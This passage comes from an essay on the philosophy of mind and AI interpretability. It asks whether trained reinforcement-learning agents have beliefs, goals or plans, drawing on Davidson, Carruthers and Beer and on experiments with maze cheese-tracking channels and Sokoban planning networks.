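We can still tell whether a value estimate is wrong by comparing it with the rewards that follow. If the mouse will reach the cheese on its 15th step, the discounted reward is 10 × 0.99¹⁴, or about 8.7. Suppose the critic, which estimates future reward during training, assigns 8.7 to a square near the corner when the cheese is at the far end of the maze. That estimate is too high, whether or not any of the critic's activations represent cheese. Expected reward is therefore a good candidate for what the critic represents. This does not show that the policy wants reward, because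 after training the policy can choose its moves without the critic's estimates.

### Whether a network's history should matter

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) objects that philosophers have not adequately justified using an AI system's training history to determine what its states represent. AI systems are artefacts, and an artefact's function may depend on the intentions of the people who make and use it. The paper therefore proposes "deployment functions". If a company uses a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is the chatbot's function, even if it was trained to predict the next word. The function of a component is whatever it does to help the chatbot answer those questions.

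A component can have a function even if its engineers do not know how it works. Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because certain minerals in it form structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing of these structures, but the paper argues that forming them was still the minerals' function, because it served the builders' purpose. Its main argument for deployment functions is that interpretability researchers usually want to explain how a network performs the task people use it for now, and the network's history matters little to that explanation.

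Deployment functions help diagnose faults. If people use the maze network to find cheese, a pattern that takes the mouse to an empty corner is malfunctioning. But if they later used the same network to send the mouse to the corner, the pattern would have a new function even though nothing inside the network had changed. An engineer therefore cannot use deployment functions to determine whether a network is pursuing something its users don't want. Wild animals also have no deployment functions, because nobody deploys them.

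Theories based on history also face an older objection. Donald Davidson imagined that a chance collision of particles produces an exact replica of him, which he called Swampman. Swampman would speak and act just as Davidson did. But because Swampman has no history of selection or learning, teleosemantics implies that he has no beliefs or desires.

Butlin considers a similar case in machine learning, in which engineers record the behavior of a network trained by reinforcement learning and use supervised learning to train a second network to imitate it. Butlin holds that only the first network is an agent, because only its learning was sensitive to instrumental value. On this view, that would be true even if the two networks ended up with identical parameters and so behaved identically.

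Defenders of historical theories reply that an appearance of design can mislead us. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembles a copy of his old car. The needle of the copy's "fuel gauge" does not move with the amount of fuel. It was never for measuring fuel, so the gauge is not broken, though we might want to say it is. Millikan and Neander compare beliefs with water. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical composition would not be water, and states that seem just like beliefs might not be beliefs. On this view, a theory of content should explain the minds of actual creatures, and our intuitions about Swampman are not a good test of it.

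Biologists also classify some things by their history, so a kidney that no longer works is still a kidney. Such categories can be scientifically respectable, but an engineer may not need them to predict a network's behaviour. The two engineers' networks will take the same route through any maze and respond in the same way if someone changes their activations. Their histories matter only to whether a walk to an empty corner is a mistake, which it may be for one network but not the other.

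## Whether attributions need language, concepts or stable sensory categories

A dog chases a cat, loses sight of it and barks at the foot of a tree. Most people would say that the dog thinks the cat is up there. Donald Davidson used this example, which comes from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, to argue that the dog does not think this. If Davidson was right, the dog has no belief that success semantics or teleosemantics could assign a content to.

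### The cat in the maple

Suppose a dog chases a cat and then barks up a maple, which is also the oldest tree in the garden. An observer could say that the dog thinks the cat went up the tree, up the maple, or up the oldest tree. A person can believe one of these without believing the others, but nothing the dog does seems to favour one description. Davidson concluded that the dog has no thought with definite content, and therefore no thought.

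Davidson also held that each belief gets its content from its relations to many other beliefs. Someone who thinks about a tree normally believes that trees grow, have leaves and need soil. Starzak and Newen's *How to ascribe beliefs to animals* quotes Davidson's claim that a belief about a thing requires "endless true beliefs" about it. On his view, if too many of these beliefs are false or missing, the thought is not about trees. Hardly anyone would credit a dog with so many beliefs about trees.

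Stephen Stich started from a similar view but drew a weaker conclusion. He argued that we can state someone's belief in our own words only if that person shares enough of our other beliefs. A dog does not, so no sentence of ours states what it believes. On Starzak and Newen's reading, animals may have beliefs, but we could never say what those beliefs are, so we couldn't use them to explain anything. Other philosophers think that Stich, like Davidson, meant to deny that animals have beliefs.

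Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, finds a logical gap in the argument from definite content. Beliefs and sentences both have definite content, but to conclude that beliefs require language, Davidson also had to show that nothing except language can have definite content, and he did not. It is also doubtful whether all human beliefs have definite content. Even if thought must have the structure of a language, a creature that cannot speak might think in an internal code of the kind Jerry Fodor proposed.

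### Whether a believer needs the concept of belief

Davidson had a stronger argument, which Roskies reconstructs in three steps:

1. A creature with any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature with beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature with the concept of belief has language.

It follows that a creature without language has no beliefs, desires or other propositional attitudes. The argument is valid, but it is sound only if the second and third steps are both true under the same meaning of "the concept of belief".

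On a demanding reading, having the concept of belief means understanding that someone else can hold a false belief. Psychologists test this by asking children where a person will look for an object that someone moved while that person was away. Many developmental psychologists think children first pass at about four. But children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they have beliefs. Some later experiments suggest that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk. If those experiments are right, the concept doesn't require language, and if they are wrong, young children have beliefs without the concept. In either case, the argument that belief requires the concept of belief, which in turn requires language, fails.

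Davidson probably had something weaker in mind, because he treated surprise as a sign of the concept. He thought a creature is surprised only if it notices that the world is not as it took it to be. Roskies replies that infants can be surprised before they speak. In one experiment, five-month-olds watched an experimenter put a toy behind a screen and then add a second one. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys and apes also look longer at unexpected outcomes.

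This reply is less decisive than it seems. Looking longer shows that the result didn't match the infant's expectation, but Davidson required a belief about one's own belief. Roskies suggests that an infant has a concept of reality if it compares an image of the hidden toys with what it sees and trusts what it sees. By that standard, a Q-learning agent has the concept too, because it corrects its expectations when a different reward arrives. Either the concept of belief requires so little that few learning systems lack it, or the looking experiments do not show that infants have it.

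On an intermediate reading, a creature must attribute mental states to others but need not attribute false beliefs. Low-ranking primates approach food near a dominant male only when he cannot see it, so some animals seem to track what others know. It is less clear whether they attribute beliefs as such.

The second step of Davidson's argument is the weakest. Roskies argues that a creature would need to be able to believe things before it could have beliefs about its beliefs. No single reading makes both the second and third steps true. The argument is tempting because we read the second step weakly, as saying that believers must be able to register a mismatch, and the third strongly, as saying that only speakers can discuss beliefs.

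### Describing a thought from outside

Stich's difficulty remains, because a dog could have beliefs that we cannot state. Carruthers, in *On Being Simple Minded*, replies that a thought can exist even if nobody else can think it. Einstein, for example, may have had thoughts too sophisticated for anyone else to think. We can still describe such thoughts from outside. When an ape pushes a stick into a termite mound, we may not know whether it distinguishes termites from ants or knows that termites reproduce. We can still say that it wants to eat the termites in the mound and believes, of them, that they are there.

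People describe one another's beliefs in this way too. In an example Starzak and Newen take from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, a boy comes home crying after his first day at school. His mother tells his father that the boy thinks Ms Sanchez is too strict. The boy doesn't know his teacher's name, but the description explains why he is crying. No two people share all their background beliefs, so if Stich's standard ruled out describing dogs' beliefs, it would also rule out much of what we say about each other's beliefs. The standard has to be enough similarity for the purpose at hand.

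A description from outside could still be true of a creature with no beliefs, such as a moth that flies to a lamp. Starzak and Newen therefore ask whether a creature has beliefs before asking what it believes. On their view, a belief is an informational state that is not tied to one response and can combine with different desires and other beliefs. An ant that detects oleic acid on a dead nestmate carries the body out of the nest, and the smell alone is enough to predict this. A piping plover can learn which people are harmless, but when it recognizes a predator near its nest, its only response is to pretend to have a broken wing. Vervet monkeys respond to each kind of predator with its own kind of escape, but they use what they know about social relations in many different ways. States can meet these conditions to different degrees, so an animal's states may be more or less like beliefs.

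Carruthers sets a stricter condition. A creature must have separate belief states and desire states, and these must interact in ways that depend on the structure of their contents. It isn't enough that an observer can usefully interpret the creature as having them. Carruthers argues that honey bees meet this condition, because they can use one piece of information for two purposes:

| What the bee represents | What it wants | What it does |
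|---|---|---|
| The nectar is 200 metres north of the hive, and the bee is at the hive | Nectar | Flies 200 metres north |
| The nectar is 200 metres north of the hive, and the bee is at the nectar | The hive | Flies 200 metres south |

Bees also combine what other bees report with what they already know. In one experiment, researchers trained some bees to visit a feeder on a boat in the middle of a lake and others to visit a feeder on the shore, equally far from the hive. When the researchers made the sugar solution in both feeders much richer, both groups danced to advertise it. None of the bees that watched flew out over the lake. As the boat moved nearer to the far shore, more of them did, so they were not just avoiding water. Carruthers presents this as evidence that bees check a report against a mental map. Scientists have failed to replicate another experiment that seemed to show such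 maps, so it is less certain that bees have them than that they use directions in two ways.

None of this requires the bee to have a word for nectar, or to distinguish nectar from every other sweet liquid.

### Coarse-grained contents

In asking about the maple, Davidson assumes that the dog's belief must match one of our sentences. Roskies notes that several philosophers think propositions are not sentences. For Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, a proposition is the set of possible worlds, or ways things could be, in which it is true. On this view, the dog's belief divides possible situations into those that fit it and those that do not, and we use words only to indicate where the division falls.

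This gives Davidson's question an answer. "The cat is up the maple" and "the cat is up the tree" pick out different sets, because only the second includes situations in which the tree is an oak. If the dog would have behaved in the same way at the foot of an oak, in all the conditions that anyone could test, then the oak situations belong in the set and "up the tree" is the better description. "Up the maple" would attribute a distinction that the dog doesn't make. In general, if C is the content attributed to an agent, then for any two situations s and s′ that the agent can never tell apart,

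s is in C if and only if s′ is in C

The condition excludes only distinctions that a dog can never make, even in good light and at close range. A dog may fail to tell a cat from a bag at dusk, but if its belief then covered both cats and bags, the dog could never be mistaken in taking one for the other.

Sets of possible worlds are too coarse to serve as the contents of some human beliefs. All truths of arithmetic hold in every possible world, so anyone who believed one of them would believe them all. People can also have beliefs that depend on distinctions they can't draw themselves. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can wonder whether elms are dying out, because she uses a word that other people apply correctly. A dog can't rely on other speakers in this way, so it is more reasonable to limit a dog's beliefs to distinctions it can draw than to limit a person's. Millikan would reject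 this limit even for animals. On her view, a frog's state means "food" even though the frog also snaps at inedible pellets, but this more specific content doesn't help predict what the frog will do.

### How a creature divides up its world

To apply this idea, an observer needs to know what distinctions the creature makes. Bermúdez's approach starts with how it "carves up" its world into bounded individuals. The infants who expected two toys, for example, seem to treat the toys as separate things that continue to exist out of sight. If they had seen only a patch of colour disappear behind a screen, it is hard to see why one toy should have held their attention longer than two.

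Bermúdez argues that some creatures without language really think, using structured representations to choose between actions, but that they cannot have certain thoughts. In Butterfill's account of the argument, using "not" requires thinking about how the truth of one thought bears on the truth of another, and people can think about a thought only through a sentence that expresses it. Creatures without language would therefore be unable to have thoughts involving "not", "every" or "if". They might have a simpler substitute for "not", which Bermúdez calls protonegation, that applies to a property ("absent" rather than "present") instead of a whole thought.

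Butterfill doubts both steps. Someone who thinks that the cat is not here is thinking about the cat, and doesn't seem to be thinking about truth. And since Bermúdez admits that we have little idea what carries thought in creatures without language, he cannot show that sentences are required.

In a 2003 review in the London Review of Books, Fodor objected to Bermúdez's search for behavioural criteria that would tell us when an animal has a given thought. He argued that science seldom supplies such criteria, and that what exists is a separate question from how anyone could find out. One of Bermúdez's criteria is that a desire is for whatever would end the behaviour it causes. But an animal that has eaten may keep gathering food to store, and eating salted peanuts makes people want more of them. The criterion also works poorly in the maze, where reaching the cheese ends the run whatever the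 network's goal is.

Fodor's objection counts against defining thought in terms of behaviour, but not against using behaviour as evidence of thought. Some of the best evidence available comes from experiments on what a creature treats as the same thing.

### The argument from unstable categories

One can deny that some trained policies have beliefs without mentioning language at all. The argument is about sensory categories, the internal groupings of inputs that later processing treats alike:

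1. To believe or want something about X, an agent must represent X.
2. To represent X, an agent must have a category that picks out X again on other occasions.
3. Some policies have no such category for X.
4. So those policies have no beliefs or goals about X.

Dennett would reject the first premise, because he requires only that attributing the belief or goal predicts behaviour well. Anyone who thinks beliefs are internal states will probably accept the premise for beliefs. It is less certain for goals, since an agent might reliably bring about an outcome without representing it.

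The second premise is plausible because a representation must be capable of being wrong. Suppose an activation responds to the cheese in one maze, to a bend in the wall in the next and to the mouse's own position in a third. Nothing would then make one of these responses correct and the others mistakes. Starzak and Newen include something like this premise in their account, on which believers must be able to sort new information and will typically recognise an object, property or kind of situation when they encounter it again.

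How much this premise requires depends on what "stable" means. A category is stable across appearances if it still applies to the same thing when the light, position or background changes. Some stability of this kind is necessary, because without it the agent could not recognise anything twice, but no animal has it completely.

A category is stable across contexts and tasks if the agent groups things the same way when its task or desires change. Carruthers describes an experiment in which rats explored a maze and found food in two places, a small dark room and a large white one. The next day, somewhere else, they received food in a different large white room and a shock in a different small dark one. Back in the maze, they went straight to the white room. They had applied what they learned about one dark room to another, and used it to avoid a place where they had found food. Beliefs need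 this kind of stability because a belief has to be able to combine with different desires, but a goal that an agent pursues in only one setting may not need it.

A category is stable across retraining if the same training procedure produces it every time. The argument does not require this, because two networks that were trained in the same way but group their inputs differently may each have stable categories, just as two people may each classify wines consistently, yet differently from each other. Stability across retraining still matters a great deal to an engineer, because what she learns about one network may be false of the next.

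### Colour, shape and the random seed

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually chose the gem, as though it wanted yellow things. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why.

They first found a flaw in the original test. The agent received the image shrunk from 512 pixels wide to 64, which made the line vanish about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. In many runs the agent therefore had no red line to choose. They fixed this by using mazes of 5 by 5 squares, without dead ends, in which both objects were always large enough to see.

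They then trained 100 agents in exactly the same way except for the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting parameters and the mazes it meets in training. Most of the agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before, though several had no preference. But when the line was green, many chose the line, while others still chose the gem. The agents mostly remained competent, so they were not just wandering. (A trained agent took about four steps to reach an object, and one moving at random took 96.)

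The way the image encodes colour probably explains this. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is (255, 255, 0), so a yellow line appears in both the red and the green channel, and an agent can learn to find it through either.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
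| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

This table assumes a black background, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek used in later experiments. An agent that relies on the green channel sees only the gem when the alternative is a red line. When the alternative is a green line, it sees both objects, and their shapes may then affect its choice. The reverse is true for an agent that relies on the red channel. So an agent can appear to choose by colour in one test and by shape in another while using the same channel in both.

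Their data support this explanation but do not fully confirm it. When they offered a red line and a green line to 100 agents trained on black backgrounds, the agents divided roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose a yellow gem over a red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had also learned something about shape. Agents trained on a red line could have learned it only through the red channel, in which a yellow line looks identical. Yet about half of them chose a red gem over a yellow line, which remains unexplained.

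Each of these agents has stable categories, although they differ from ours and vary with the seed. A trained network's parameters are fixed, so an agent that detects its target through the green channel will do so in every maze. To that agent, yellow (255, 255, 0), green (0, 255, 0) and white (255, 255, 255) are alike. Saying that it wants the yellow thing therefore attributes to it a distinction it cannot make. Saying that it wants the thing that is bright in the green channel avoids this error and also correctly predicts that it will choose a green line over a red one. The third premise of the argument is true of these agents if X is a yellow line, but false if X is whatever is bright in the green channel.

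Agents trained with different random seeds can behave very differently. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels. Only one was both highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another had no colour preference and did well in every test. A third did worse than an agent moving at random when both lines were pure red, green or blue. An observer who had studied only one of these agents would have been wrong about most of the others.

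### Categories behind shuffled inputs

A policy might also seem to lack stable categories because its inputs have no fixed meaning. In *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, Tang and Ha (2021) built agents that keep working when their inputs are shuffled. In one task, an agent had to swing up a pole on a moving cart and balance it, using five readings of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation. Shuffling the readings lowered an ordinary network's average score from 593 points to 38, but Tang and Ha's agent averaged 472 points with the usual order and 471 with the readings shuffled.

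Their agent sends each reading to a separate copy of the same small module. The module doesn't know which reading it has. It has to work this out from how the signal changes over time and how it responds to the agent's last action. It then produces a key k, which reflects what kind of signal it seems to be receiving, and a value v, which is the reading itself. The next layer combines the messages from all the modules. In simplified form, each number in the combined code is

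m = Σ_b σ(q · k_b) v_b

where b runs over the inputs, q is a fixed list of numbers and σ is a fixed function. The term σ(q · k_b) is the weight that input b receives. Suppose one signal gets a weight of 0.8 and has the value 2, while another gets 0.1 and has the value 5. The sum is 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.1. If someone swaps the two wires and the modules identify the signals correctly, the same terms appear in the other order and the sum is still 2.1.

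Tang and Ha ran the same episode with the readings both in order and shuffled, and the combined code was identical. They could also partly recover the original readings from the code, some much better than others. The code that controls this agent's actions has a stable meaning even though no input channel does. Unstable inputs therefore don't establish that a policy lacks stable categories.

The agents did worse if the experimenters reshuffled the inputs repeatedly during a run. The table gives average scores.

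| Task | Never reshuffled | Every 500 steps | Every 100 steps | Every 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pole | 472 | 407 | 242 | 107 |
| Walking (simulated ant) | 2,576 | 2,548 | 2,406 | 2,053 |
| Driving round a track | 801 | 805 | 768 | 732 |
| Pong | 21 | 18 | −10 | −20 |

In the pole task, each module has a memory. After a shuffle, that memory is of a signal the module no longer receives, and the module needs time to identify the new one. With a shuffle every 25 steps, the agent lost most of its ability to balance the pole, and in Pong it lost almost every point. Keeping the agent from settling on a grouping made it fail at both tasks. This suggests that a policy with no stable grouping at all would rarely be competent enough for anyone to want to attribute goals to it.

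Tang and Ha also tested the driving agent's stability across appearances by replacing the green grass around the track with four images it had never seen. It scored 801 on grass and 661, 646, 503 and 171 on the images. A comparison agent scored 901 on grass and below zero on all four images. Tang and Ha's agent had learned to attend to the edges of the road, and this seems to have carried over well to two of the new backgrounds, less well to a third and badly to the fourth.

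### Sorting without a detector

The colour agents and the shuffled agents both have internal groupings, though not where or what one might expect. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) describes an agent that sorts objects reliably but may have no such groupings. The agent moves from side to side to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. It has seven distance sensors and a 14-neuron network that Beer developed by simulated evolution. It scored 97% on 10,000 trials with random starting positions.

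The agent moves to centre each object in its view, then scans back and forth across it. If the object is a circle, the scans narrow until the agent is underneath it, and if it is a diamond, the agent moves away. Beer tested the agent on shapes between the two and found that width was the main cue. The circle was 30 units wide and the diamond about 42. The agent generally caught objects narrower than about 33 units and avoided wider ones, but it also caught many that were about 40 units wide, a width it had never encountered during its evolution.

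Beer then changed circles into diamonds, and diamonds into circles, at different moments during the fall. The result depended on the exact timing of the change. If the agent had decided early which kind of object it faced, a later change should have made no difference. During the first scan, the agent seemed committed to catching a circle. It seemed uncommitted during later scans, but committed again each time it reversed direction. Its response was settled only when the movement was nearly complete.

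Beer found no circle detector or corner detector in the network, and no evidence that any combination of neurons represented width. The same neurons were active at several points in both kinds of trial. Their effect depended on where the object was, how the agent was moving and what had happened just before. Beer concluded that the network doesn't "know" the difference between circles and diamonds, and that the distinction arises only as the network, the body and the falling object interact.

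When Beer held the normally falling objects still at a distance of 75 units, the agent centred itself under circles and avoided diamonds. At 50 units it did the reverse. This reversal never mattered in normal trials, because the agent would already have caught or avoided the object by that distance. But it means the agent's response to circles is not stable across contexts, even though it catches them reliably in the context for which it evolved.

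The network's activity must differ between circles and diamonds, because the neurons drive the motors and the agent ends up in different places. A probe might well detect that difference late in a trial. But the difference would amount to a category only if it affected later processing in the same way each time, and Beer's findings make this doubtful.

In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Clark accepts Beer's analysis of this agent but doubts that it extends to agents that do know the difference. A child playing the same game might move towards a diamond and realise at once that it was a mistake, but be unable to stop. To describe this, we have to separate what the child judges from what her body does, and a representation of the diamond is a natural way to do so. Clark also rejects the idea that a decision has to be irreversible, since people make firm decisions and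 then change their minds. The evolved agent has a single network for judging and acting, so its movements are the only evidence of its judgements, and it cannot judge correctly and act wrongly.

Clark's example shows that to have beliefs about circles, Beer's agent would need a state that registers "circle" and could lead it to catch circles in one game and avoid them in another. Such a state would give us a reason to separate what the agent believed from what it did, which we lack because the agent plays only one game.

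### Which attributions survive

The argument from unstable categories is stronger against beliefs than against goals. Beer's agent probably has no category for circles and no beliefs about them. Yet it reaches the falling circle from a wide range of starting positions and corrects its course on the way. If a goal is an outcome that behaviour converges on in this way, the agent has one, at least while objects keep falling. This definition is less demanding than the one psychologists test by devaluation, and it allows an agent to have a goal without representing it.

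An observer can attribute even a coarse goal of this kind only by comparing the agent with one that is indifferent to the outcome. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent heading for a yellow line also stepped on an invisible object in about 20% of runs, because it was on the way. Reaching an object that often was therefore not evidence that the agent sought it, and the strongest preference they could expect to see was an agent choosing an object 80% of the time.

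The description of the goal should then be no finer than the distinctions the agent makes.

| Agent | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Maze agent that relies on the green channel | A goal of reaching things that are bright in that channel | A goal of reaching yellow things |
| Driving agent with shuffled inputs | A goal of following the track, on grass and some other backgrounds | A category of road that works on any background |
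| Beer's agent | A goal of catching narrow objects while they fall | A belief that an object is a circle |
| Honey bee | A belief about where nectar is | A belief about nectar as opposed to every other sweet liquid |

A sceptic will answer that this concedes nearly everything. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl also ends up at the bottom, and nobody thinks it wants to. If we have to describe an agent's goal as "whatever is bright in the green channel", we seem to be describing a trigger, like the smell that makes an ant carry out its dead. On this view, the philosopher first made the interesting claim that the agent wanted the yellow line, and now merely describes its behaviour and adds the word "wants".

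The maze network can go round an obstacle and the marble cannot, so the comparison between them is weak. The small mazes in the colour experiments had no dead ends and took about four steps to solve, so they give much weaker evidence of this ability than the large ones. A target can also be a goal, rather than just a trigger, even if our description of it is odd. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers for which people have no everyday words, and we can still say that they seek the flowers.

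The sceptic has a better case about belief. The bee uses one piece of information about direction for two different ends, and the rat changes what it does about one dark room after learning about another. None of the experiments on colour, shuffled inputs or falling circles tested for anything like this, because each agent had only one task. An observer could train one network on two tasks that need opposite responses to the same object and see whether a change in one carries over to the other. With a single-task network, the remaining option is to intervene on the internal states that track the object.

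## Experiments that look for goals and plans inside trained policies

In 2023, Mini and colleagues looked inside the maze network for states that track the cheese and changed them to see whether the mouse moved differently. Later studies looked inside agents that push boxes, forage for food or cross a grid written out as text.

### Channels that track the cheese

The maze network passes its image through 15 convolutional layers. These apply the same small filters at every position, so the activations keep the layout of the image. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues compared these grids across copies of a maze that differed only in where the cheese was. In 11 of the 128 channels, the high activations moved with the cheese.

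They hypothesized that these 11 channels affect the mouse's moves only through the cheese's position. To test this, they replaced the channels' activations with those from other mazes, which should change the mouse's moves only when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze. Across 200 mazes, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the activations came from mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and in 11% when they came from mazes with the cheese in the same place. The channels therefore carry the cheese's position to the later layers, but the 11% result suggests that they also carry something else about the maze.

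Mini and colleagues got a weaker result from a broader test, in which they measured the average change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

If the hypothesis were exactly right, the 0.88% would be close to zero, but it is larger than the effect of replacing random channels. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have picked out channels that have an unusually strong effect on behaviour in general. They also point out that the same average could come from many tiny changes or from a few large ones at important squares.

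### Redirecting the mouse

Mini and colleagues then set a single activation in one of the 11 channels to a high value. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. The edit worked best for places near the route to the top-right corner. It sometimes failed, just as the mouse sometimes doesn't go to real cheese.

To measure how well such edits worked, they removed the cheese and calculated the probability that the mouse would walk straight to the chosen square. Long routes are less probable than short ones, so they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the *t* moves:

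P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t)

In 13 by 13 mazes, the per-move probability averaged 0.647 when Mini and colleagues edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. This difference compounds, so a 20-move route is about four times as probable at 0.695 per move as at 0.647. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that parts of the network they had not found also respond to cheese. A single high activation may also poorly imitate the pattern that real cheese produces.

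In another experiment, they recorded the network's activations for a maze with and without its cheese, and subtracted the second set from the first to get a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the network ran made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese. In several mazes, this had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image, though in at least one it did not. Adding the vector did not make the mouse more likely to turn towards the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the mouse there, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away.

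Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as representations of a goal, but the experiments fit at least as well with the view that the channels register where the cheese is. Editing them changes where the mouse heads, and subtracting the cheese vector works much like hiding the cheese. Similarly, a rat that cannot smell food stops approaching it, but doesn't want it any less. An edit that made the mouse avoid the cheese while leaving the cheese's position intact in the later layers would be better evidence of a separate state for wanting.

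### Three conditions for planning

The maze network can do well by responding to the walls and cheese in front of it. Thinking ahead matters more in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 board. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether an agent trained on this game plans. The agent was model-free, meaning its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a procedure for searching through possible moves. It was a three-layer network with memory, and it made three passes, called ticks, through all its layers before each move.

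By their definition, an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

1. It forms plans, which are sequences of possible future actions.
2. It evaluates these plans by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

To test the first condition, they guessed that the network might represent a plan by encoding, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each variable has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. They trained linear probes to predict these values from the 32 activations that each layer has for a square. These probes did far better than similar probes trained on the board itself, so the network had already computed much of what is needed to predict its own future moves. Adding the neighbouring squares' activations hardly helped, which means that the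 network stores the information about each square at that square.

An activation can predict a move without being part of a plan, because the layout of the board might cause both the activation and the move. Bush and colleagues therefore studied how the predictions developed from tick to tick. When they drew the probes' output as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several often grew at once. This resembles bidirectional search, which looks for a path from both ends until the two parts meet.

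Some routes also changed in ways that suggest evaluation. In one level, the arrows first showed a box going down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Within a few ticks, they showed it going a longer way round. In other levels, two boxes had routes to the same target until one route switched to a different target. When the experimenters added a wall across a route, the arrows went round it, but when they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the arrows changed in only some levels. These are all selected examples, so the evidence for the second condition is weaker than for the first.

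In a more systematic test, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for up to five steps before its first move, and the probes' predictions became more accurate as it waited. They also built levels in which the obvious first push would block a corridor that had another box and target at its far end. When the corridors were two squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time. When they were 14 squares long, it needed three extra steps to do so. One would expect this if a search had to spread along the corridor before it could affect the first move. A learned reaction to how the entrance looked would not obviously need more time for a longer corridor.

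### Changing the plan

For the third condition, Bush and colleagues used the probes to edit the plan. A linear probe has a vector *w* for each value, such as "never", and measures how far the activations *g* at a square point in that direction. Replacing *g* with

g′ = g + w

should therefore make the network treat the square as one that the agent will never enter. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, in which the agent normally took the short one. They added the vector for "never" along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried random vectors of similar size.

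| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's path, probe vectors | Box's path, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors clearly did better than random vectors, especially in the third layer. But the random vectors often worked too, and their success varied widely from one set to another, so general disruption may have caused some of the detours. Each column is also based on only 25 hand-made levels, which the experimenters rotated and reflected to make 200.

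A further experiment is more persuasive because it improved the agent's performance, which is usually harder than making it worse. In another 200 levels, the agent always failed unless it had extra time. Adding vectors that marked either the way into the corridor or a push that kept the entrance clear let it solve some of them without extra time. The effect depended on the layer. In the second layer, marking the agent's path worked well, but marking the box's path did no better than random vectors.

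### How the network builds a route

Probes show what information a network contains but not how the network produces it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another Sokoban network of the same design. They inspected all 96 channels in its three layers and found that 59 represent routes. In one of these path channels, for example, a high activation at a square means that a box there will go right. Anyone who knows what each channel represents can read the plan from the channels without training a probe.

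If the path channels store the plan, erasing their contents should greatly reduce the share of levels the network solves. Taufeeque and colleagues set the channels' earlier values to zero and let the network recompute them from a single observation. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% when they erased the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels. Part of the difference is due to the number of channels, but erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%.

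They also edited the channels to make the agent choose a different move, and compared the results with edits based on probes.

| What they edited | Success at changing the move |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass on the next move | 99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

The probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that correlate with the plan but do not control the moves. The agent-movement channels score low partly because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. The channels with the top score hold only the next move and are close to the network's output, so their score is little evidence about planning.

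The routes grow through kernels, small grids of weights that determine how the activation at one square affects the squares around it. Some kernels start a short piece of route beside boxes and targets, and others extend it. In the channel for boxes going right, a high activation at one square raises the activation at the next square to the right. A second kernel works in the opposite direction, so routes can also grow backwards from a target. Other kernels pass activation between channels for different directions, which lets a route turn. Their weights are smaller than those for going straight, so routes tend to turn only when something is in the way.

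Walls produce negative activations, and the same kernels carry these back along the route and erase it. In one level, a route growing back from a target went up, turned right at a wall and then ran into a second wall. Negative activation spread back from the second wall, and the route switched to the other branch at an earlier fork. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activation at the second wall to be positive, the network did not backtrack, and its final plan went through that wall.

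When there are two complete routes for the same box, the channels for the two directions suppress each other until only one stays active. After the researchers removed the weights between those channels, both routes remained.

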